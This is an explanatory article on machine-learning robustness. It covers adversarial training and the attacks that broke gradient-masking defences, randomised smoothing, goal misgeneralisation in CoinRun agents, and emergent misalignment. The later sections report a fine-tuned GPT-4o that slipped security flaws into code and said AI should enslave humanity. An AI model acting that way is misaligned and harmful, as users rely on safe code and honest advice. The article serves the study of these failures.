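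Errors in flight also tend to occur in consecutive frames. Training mixes pictures from many trips and kinds of weather, but a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather per trip. If fog makes the model miss an obstacle in one frame, the model will probably miss it in the next frame too. A system that can tolerate an occasional missed frame may fail when many are missed in a row, so the average error rate per frame is not enough to judge its safety.

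A robot can sometimes avoid distribution shift by staying close to its training conditions. For example, a drone that learned a model of its own motion from slow flights can avoid sharp turns at high speed. Developers can also limit where and in what weather a system operates, which makes it safer but less useful.

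## Defences against adversarial perturbations

Adversarial training trains a classifier on inputs that an attack program has perturbed. The program can generate any number of these inputs, so small perturbations are easier to prepare for than a change such as snow, which requires someone to find pictures with snow in them.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each picture within the perturbation budget:

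min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. In each round, the program takes a batch of pictures, makes a small random change to each, and applies several steps of projected gradient descent to raise the loss. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels. The adjusted network has different weak points, so the next round needs new perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten attack steps of two grey levels each and limited the total change to any pixel to eight levels.

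The earlier example with one strong value and 1,000 faint ones shows how this changes the learned rule. An input from the first category has a strong value of 1 and faint values of 0.1, and the attacker can lower each of them by 0.2. If the model gives the strong value a weight of a and each faint value a weight of b, neither of them negative, its output in the worst case is

0.8a − 100b

Any nonzero weight b on the faint values makes the worst case worse, so the best b is zero. After ordinary training, the faint values supplied ten-elevenths of the output.

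Both rules fitted the original examples. Adversarial training selects between them by assuming that the correct label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. This assumption is safe when the pixels in a picture of a panda change by at most one grey level, but it does not hold for every task. For example, a program that sorts grey squares into lighter and darker than level 128 should change its answer when a square goes from 130 to 126, but adversarial training with a budget of four levels would raise its loss for doing so.

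### The price in computing and accuracy

Adversarial training is slow because the attack has to run again for every batch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with ten attack steps takes nine times the usual compute. Robust networks also tend to need more parameters and data than ordinary ones.

Defended models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. The defended models averaged 87.5% on unaltered pictures, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. That classifier has a different design, so the comparison exaggerates the accuracy lost to the defence. The average gap was 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact design match. A drop from 96% to 88%, for example, triples the number of errors.

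Even the second comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the ordinary scores come from other people's training runs. Many of the defended models also learned from millions of extra pictures, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to the defence. The gap is smaller for the ten most robust models, which averaged 93.65%.

### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by robust accuracy. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, an attacker can change every value in an image by up to 8/255, or eight grey levels. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If someone finds a more effective attack on a particular model, RobustBench ranks that model by the lower accuracy. The table shows the best entry from selected years and an ordinary network for comparison.

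| Year | Training pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 only | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 and extra photographs, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10 and 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |
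| | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The first entry is the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the last, from 2024, is by Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points in the first two years and by about 8 in the next four, although the last entry used 6,000 synthetic images for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

In early April 2026 the 2024 entry was still at the top. A later model, MeanSparse, takes the same network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, and Bunzel calls it the most robust model. But an attack adapted to the extra operation lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it was meant to improve.

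### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the collection grow. The last term, E, is the loss that remains however large they become.

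The formula indicated that the previous record holders had trained too large a network for the amount of computation they used. A network with less than a third as many parameters then scored about a point higher with the same amount. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will eventually level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10^21. Such a long extrapolation is fragile, and a better training method would change the formula's constants.

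Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 altered test pictures that the team's best network got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, the three humans' average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the labelled object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer as the network.

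About 7% of the test pictures violate the assumption behind adversarial training that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Excluding these pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Attacks on ordinary networks seldom fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gaziv and co-authors that perturbations fool people more easily when they are generated using a robust network.

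The human ceiling is a rough estimate based on three members of the research team looking at tiny pictures. Their results imply that they also misclassified more than a tenth of the same pictures without any perturbation, so part of the ten-point shortfall comes from pictures that were already hard to classify. The perturbations were also calculated for a network, not for people. Even so, the study suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in 2026 that networks are still far less robust than human vision, at least to perturbations that fool networks and not people.

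### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most of those that seemed to work failed under a stronger attack. The usual reason is *gradient masking*, in which a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the errors.

OpenAI's article on adversarial examples describes a defence in which a classifier returns only its top answer instead of probabilities. A tiny change to the picture then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient gives no direction to follow. But every altered picture that misled the classifier before still misleads it, and an attacker can find such pictures by calculating them for a substitute model. According to the article, early adversarial training accidentally had the same flaw. Networks trained this way resisted direct attacks but often failed on pictures calculated for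 another model.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradients that were misleading or unusable. The researchers designed attacks that got around this problem and, within the rules each defence's authors had set, defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes similar results from before and after this study, including attacks on ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and on thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020.

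Most of these defences had passed their authors' own tests, but a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to try. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends testing a defence with an *adaptive attack*, one designed to break that defence by someone who knows exactly how it works. The paper describes tests with standard attacks as necessary but of very limited use on their own.

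Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, shows how convincing a false result can be. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, collects answers from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who proposed it, had reasons to trust it. It did well against AutoAttack, and when they altered a blank picture to make the network answer "cat", the picture developed cat-like features, as it does with robust networks.

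In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack was strong enough to test the defence. They rebuilt the last layer of the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on it. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

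The defence's random noise and its rule for combining answers had made the loss so jagged that the gradient was nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and calculated the perturbations on a version of the defence with a simpler combining rule. Together with routine refinements, this reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. They tested only 100 images, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

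Zhang and colleagues also made an error in their first attempt to break the defence. Fort found a bug that had allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. They needed no new techniques to break the defence, and they think the problem is mainly careless evaluation.

Adversarial training has held up against adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models and gives little protection against kinds of perturbation other than the one used in training, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*.

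### A guarantee from noise

Some researchers have looked for defences with a proof that no future attack can lower the score. *Randomised smoothing* provides such a proof for almost any classifier. It makes many noisy copies of a picture, typically 1,000 or more, by adding to each pixel value a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the system returns the most common label. Developers usually train the classifier on noisy pictures first.

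Suppose a noisy copy gets answer A with a probability of at least pA, and any other particular answer with a probability of at most pB. An attacker now moves the picture by a Euclidean distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance and still overlaps with the old one, which limits how much the probabilities can change. In the worst case, the boundaries between the answers are flat and at right angles to the attacker's direction. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). A stays ahead as long as r is smaller than the *certified radius*:

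(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is about 1.16. More noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay fixed, but it also hides more of the image, which tends to lower pA.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows a change of about five grey levels per value, compared with the eight that RobustBench uses. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows less than one grey level per value. The guarantee doesn't cover turning even a single pixel from black to white, which takes a distance of √3, or about 1.73.

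The system has to estimate pA from the noisy copies, so the guarantee always has a small chance of being wrong. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would be 1.9, but each picture would take 100,000 runs of the network.

The guarantee also applies to only one picture and one measure of distance. A sticker, a slight rotation or a change of lighting can easily move a picture much further than 1.16. Smoothing guarantees that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong, so if the classifier confidently labels a cow on sand "camel", smoothing will certify that label.

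Other methods prove robustness from the network's parameters, without random noise. One small network on RobustBench, from 2020, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at eight grey levels. The best attacks reduce its accuracy only to 32.64%, so the proven figure is nearly exact, but the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. More data also helps certified defences, though *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that each doubling of the training set brought a smaller improvement.

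### From small perturbations to natural shift

Ideally, a network that resists small perturbations would also cope better with new cameras and new places. There is good reason to expect this for random noise, such as the grain in a picture taken at night. In the earlier calculation with a roughly flat boundary, noise caused errors 1% of the time. If adversarial training doubled the distance to the nearest error, the same noise would cause errors in about two pictures in a million.

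Some researchers have reported wider benefits. An early version of RobustBench's website cites studies by Xie and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues (both 2019) on perturbations that were not used in training the networks. It also cites two studies from 2020, by Salman and colleagues and by Utrera and colleagues, on reusing robust networks for new tasks. The website lists these studies to explain why small perturbations are still interesting, so the list is not a balanced review.

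In the broadest comparison, Taori and colleagues tested adversarial training and other methods meant to improve robustness. Most of these methods gave no protection against natural shifts.

The cow-and-camel model with two numbers per picture, 1 for the animal and 3 for the background, suggests why. An attacker who can lower each number by 0.5 leaves 0.5 of the animal signal and 2.5 of the background signal, so the background goes from three times as strong as the animal to five times as strong. With cross-entropy loss and weights that start at zero, adversarial training would therefore raise the background's share of the output on ordinary pictures from 90% to about 94%. If the attacker could lower each number by 1, the animal signal would be useless and the model would rely on the background alone.

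Adversarial training would discourage a network from using a shortcut that is a weaker signal than the intended feature, such as a faint pattern that a hospital's scanner leaves across the whole X-ray. But a metal marker in the corner of the image is bold enough to survive any small perturbation, and the network could go on using it to recognise the hospital.

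## Unintended rules and goals in language models and agents

A network that relies on a metal marker in an X-ray can at worst give a wrong diagnosis, but a similar shortcut can lead a program that takes actions to do the wrong thing skilfully. Much of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to earn more of them. Rewards guide the agent's training as labels guide a classifier's, and several different goals can earn the same reward throughout training.

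### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin earns the agent 10 points, and nothing else gives any reward. A program generated 100,000 different levels, so the agent could not memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. According to Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training.

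Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not have learned from the rewards which goal was intended.

The goal "go to the wall" would also have earned full reward. To distinguish it from "go right", the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the system that chose the agent's actions had learned different wrong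 goals, even though they were trained together on the same rewards.

The behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, whereas that of McCoy and colleagues' BERTs varied between seeds on some sentence pairs. The rewards were compatible with more than one goal, but this training method nearly always produced the same one.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for a moved coin much more often, and more variety helped further. So few examples would not have been enough to teach the shape rule in the example where the background matched the animal in 95% of pictures, because the shape rule was less accurate overall. "Reach the coin", by contrast, earns full reward in every level, so only "go right" loses reward in levels where the two rules differ.

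*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent then found coins anywhere in the level. An agent in a maze needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

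### Losing a skill or keeping it for the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. In a failure of *capability generalisation*, the agent no longer acts competently and might, for example, fall into the first pit. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. They consider the second failure potentially more dangerous, since a skilful agent can reach very bad outcomes that a clumsy one would only reach by accident.

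To tell the two apart formally, they compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken. Either it was heading for some goal R, or it was following a simple fixed rule d, such as "turn left at a wall":

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible rules

Here η is the weight that each goal or rule has before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low in the new environment but the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. The researchers calculated both probabilities for paths on a 20-by-20 grid. A smaller number in the table means the explanation makes the path more probable.

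| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path reaches the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four paths correctly, but the researchers constructed the paths to represent each kind of behaviour. They also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they had to infer the agent's goal by watching it play.

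Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is wrong. In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. That is an error only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in training had indicated that they did.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where it used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen,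 which only showed how many keys it already had.

### Many possible environments

A limited set of training levels leaves more than the goal open. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, points out that many different environments agree on the levels an agent has seen and differ on the rest. The agent is in one of them but can't tell which. Ghosh and his co-authors describe this with a probability P(M | D) for each possible environment M given the training data D. The agent that generalises best on average is then the one that achieves

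max over policies π of the average return of π in M, with M drawn from P(M | D)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it earns. Ordinary training finds the policy with the highest return on the training levels, D, as though those levels showed everything about the environment.

Suppose an agent has to name the object in a picture and may keep guessing until it is right. Once it has learned all the training pictures, it needs only one guess for each, so it never learns what to do after a mistake. Now suppose it sees a new picture for which "T-shirt" has a probability of 0.7 and "coat" 0.3. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will repeat "T-shirt" forever in 30% of such cases. An agent that rules out rejected answers would always finish within two guesses.

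The same reasoning applies to CoinRun. Suppose a reward of 10 is equally likely to be for collecting the coin or for reaching the right-hand end, and the coin is in the middle of the level. An agent that runs straight past the coin gets 5 on average, while one that collects the coin and then continues to the right gets 10 either way. The detour is worth it unless it is very risky. But the original levels don't reward an agent for hedging like this, because the coin is never out of the way.

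Ghosh's team built LEEP, an approximate version of this method. It outperformed PPO, the standard algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used, in four games from the same collection as CoinRun. More levels of the same kind would reduce uncertainty about how pits and enemies work but would not show whether the coin is the goal, since that was still unclear after 100,000 levels.

Trial and error is a good way to learn only if mistakes can be repaired. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in its way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, and if it tries this to find out, the vase will be broken before it gets any feedback.

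### A claim to have solved CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claim to have solved the problem without giving the agent any new rewards. Their algorithm, ACE, belongs to the same family as DivDis, which learns several rules and then chooses between them. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins. ACE compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at an image typical of each function and picked the intended one.

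The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels and compared it with a program that just moved or jumped to the right at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row serves as a control because it shows that an agent can collect most moved coins without trying to. There were so many levels that chance in choosing them can't explain the differences. The paper also shows the ACE agent turning back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

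"Solving" is still too strong a word for an agent that misses the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues describe the gain as more than fourfold because ACE beats the random program by 16.2 percentage points, while ordinary training beats it by only 3.6. ACE collects about a fifth more coins than ordinary training does. Some of its misses may be failures of skill, so it would help to know how often an agent rewarded for collecting moved coins succeeds. The paper gives one score per agent, so it doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. The human choice supplies the information that the training levels lacked, although it isn't a reward.

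### Detectors that missed the coin

An agent that can't work out the intended goal could still notice that something has changed and ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this by pairing a CoinRun agent with a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

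Some versions of the agent asked for help when they were unsure which action to take. Others asked when Deep SVDD, a method for detecting unusual inputs, flagged the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it. All of these did better than an agent that never asked. But an agent that asked equally often at random moments did significantly better than those that asked when unsure, and about as well as those that used Deep SVDD. The agents that asked when unsure mostly did so after they had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended. They rarely asked when they met the coin in the middle, even though the coin's position was what had changed from training.

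To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the new levels to decide when to request help. The program that received the screen image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program that received only the agent's internal representation requested help less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and tended to do so near ledges. The researchers suspect that the agent's representation contains no information about the coin.

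That would explain why no detector built on the representation could detect that the coin had moved, but the evidence is indirect. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so a program rewarded for asking at the right time could score well by asking near ledges and would gain little from also detecting the coin. Training a program only to read the coin's position from the representation would be a better test.

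Plaut, one of the researchers, reports a later version of the experiment by Czempin and others, in which the mentor kept control until the end of the level. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability, and in the other it asked at random with a fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors, including Deep SVDD and an *ensemble* of several networks, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand over control. Plaut thinks a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors were designed for. He also warns that asking at random works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. It would be a poor plan if pursuing the wrong goal killed the player.

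*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more general criticism of detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. It argues that ensembles and similar methods get worse at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones as training data increases. The CoinRun agent had trained for 200 million steps in levels where going right was always correct, so it had no reason to be uncertain about going right when the coin moved.

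Language models seem to have more useful signals. Plaut and his co-authors gave multiple-choice questions to 15 of them and found that the probability a model gave to its chosen answer helped to predict whether the answer was correct. This worked better in more capable models. In chat models, though, the probabilities were poorly calibrated, so answers given a probability of 90%, for example, were not right 90% of the time. In another experiment, his team tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and added instructions about when to abandon a task. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Plaut notes that a general reminder to be careful might have worked as well.

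### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

Plaut knows of no demonstration of goal misgeneralisation outside video games. The closest well-known result in language models is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and co-authors reported in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with a program and gets code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The examples contained nothing about politics, personal advice or the future of AI.

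The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, it said AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia's English report.

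As controls, the researchers fine-tuned one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with the requests changed so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Neither model became misaligned, so the flawed code was not enough by itself. The difference seems to lie in what the examples imply about the assistant, since it is malicious to slip flawed code to a trusting user but helpful to give it to someone who needs it for a class.

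Fine-tuning on the original examples could therefore teach at least two rules: "put security flaws in code" and "harm the user". Both fit the examples but lead to different behavior on almost all other inputs. This resembles CoinRun, except that CoinRun's rewards were right in every training level. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained the model to do something bad, but the bad behavior spread surprisingly far.

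The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary conversations. Even on these questions, four-fifths of the answers were not misaligned, so the model did not simply switch to a harmful rule. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, also says the broad effect occurs "in some cases".

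### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Later work suggests that these models learn the broad rule more easily than the narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about one follow-up study, reports that different fine-tuning runs converged on the same internal representation of general misalignment. The general solution had a lower loss than a narrow one, withstood disturbances better and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text it was pretrained on. AI safety experts who were asked before the experiments what would happen failed to predict the result.

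If the general solution does have a lower loss, ordinary training would favour it even without a separate preference for general solutions. However, the blog post is a secondary account and doesn't give the size of the difference.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow training data at least as well and was better aligned on other questions. Such a run may still exist, but it isn't easy to reach by changing the schedule.

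They also found that the misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted this activity in moderately to highly similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated questions. Both results suggest that much of the broad behaviour depends on how pretraining had already organised the model, and that the fine-tuning examples mainly activated what was already there. The same mechanism could be useful if training a model to be honest in one area made it more honest elsewhere, but these experiments don't test that.

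### Puzzles with one intended rule

Language models have become very good at some tasks in which many rules fit the examples but only one is intended. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure the ability to find the intended rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second grid exactly.

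On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. A model that scores 92.5% must select much the same rules as the puzzles' designers. This is strong evidence that a learner can find the intended rule from a few examples.

It is weaker evidence that models find the intended rule *for the intended reason*. More than one rule can produce the right grid, just as the background rule correctly labeled every cow on grass. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) checked for this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles, each based on a basic concept such as "inside" or "on top of". They asked the models to state the rule as well as draw the grid, then judged whether the stated rule captured the concept.

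When the puzzles were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did, so accuracy alone overestimated how well the models had grasped the concepts. With pictures, accuracy underestimated their grasp. The models drew far fewer grids correctly, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it.

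A stated rule may not be the one the model used, which is also true of people. The study also tested models that predate most of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, so newer models might do better on the same check. The puzzles are unusually favourable to the intended rule because their designers chose rules that a person would find natural and gave examples meant to reveal them. The CoinRun levels, in contrast, hid the difference between the two goals.

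### From image classifiers to human values

Some AI safety researchers see adversarial examples as a warning about much more powerful systems. They argue that if a network with excellent test scores hasn't learned what people mean by "panda", a network trained to recognise good outcomes may not have learned what people mean by "good". A powerful AI that searched for the plan this network scored highest would then probably find one that the network had scored wrongly. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the difficulty of making machine learning robust was one of his two critical disagreements with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who was more optimistic.

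This argument depends on the search. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and co-authors trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lay on. It made no errors on 10 million random points, yet its learned boundary was wrong in most directions, and the researchers could find points it misclassified. An evaluator with a similar record would be fine for judging ordinary plans but unsafe as the target of a search through every possible plan.

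Critics reply that modern networks capture complicated human concepts surprisingly well. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, points out that image generators produce realistic faces without leaving out the nostrils, which a programmer writing the rules for a face by hand might forget. Similarly, language models put English adjectives in the right order, although nobody programmed that order. These examples seem to weaken older arguments that a machine would disastrously leave out one part of human values.

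But generating a typical face is easier than finding the best possible plan. Suppose a model learns from a million video games played by pressing buttons at random, which beats the first opponent less than once in 10^100 games. The model can imitate those games almost perfectly. If someone then asks it for a game with a very high score, its answer will depend on parts of the game that the training data didn't cover.

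The optimists have better evidence from robust image networks. Gaziv and co-authors found that perturbations calculated to change these networks' answers also changed the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The perturbations had a length of at most 30, while two ordinary ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. Random perturbations of length 30 had no effect on people. Human vision therefore shares some of these networks' remaining weaknesses, which suggests that training can bring a network's categories closer to people's.

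It is hard to see how to apply the same training to values. A developer can assume that a small change to a picture doesn't change its correct label. Plans have no comparable measure of distance, since moving one decimal point in a prescription can make the dose poisonous. Someone would have to judge the altered plans one by one, which is slow, and people can be misled too. Mistaken values are also harder to detect than mistaken beliefs. A system with a false belief about the world will eventually make a wrong prediction, but a system with the wrong values can predict everything correctly.

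A language model can represent a value without acting on it, a problem that the comparison with classifiers leaves out because a classifier only has to recognise a panda. GPT-4o had learned enough about human values to give no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, and it presumably still had that knowledge after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its behaviour. For language models, learning what people value may be easier than learning to act on it.
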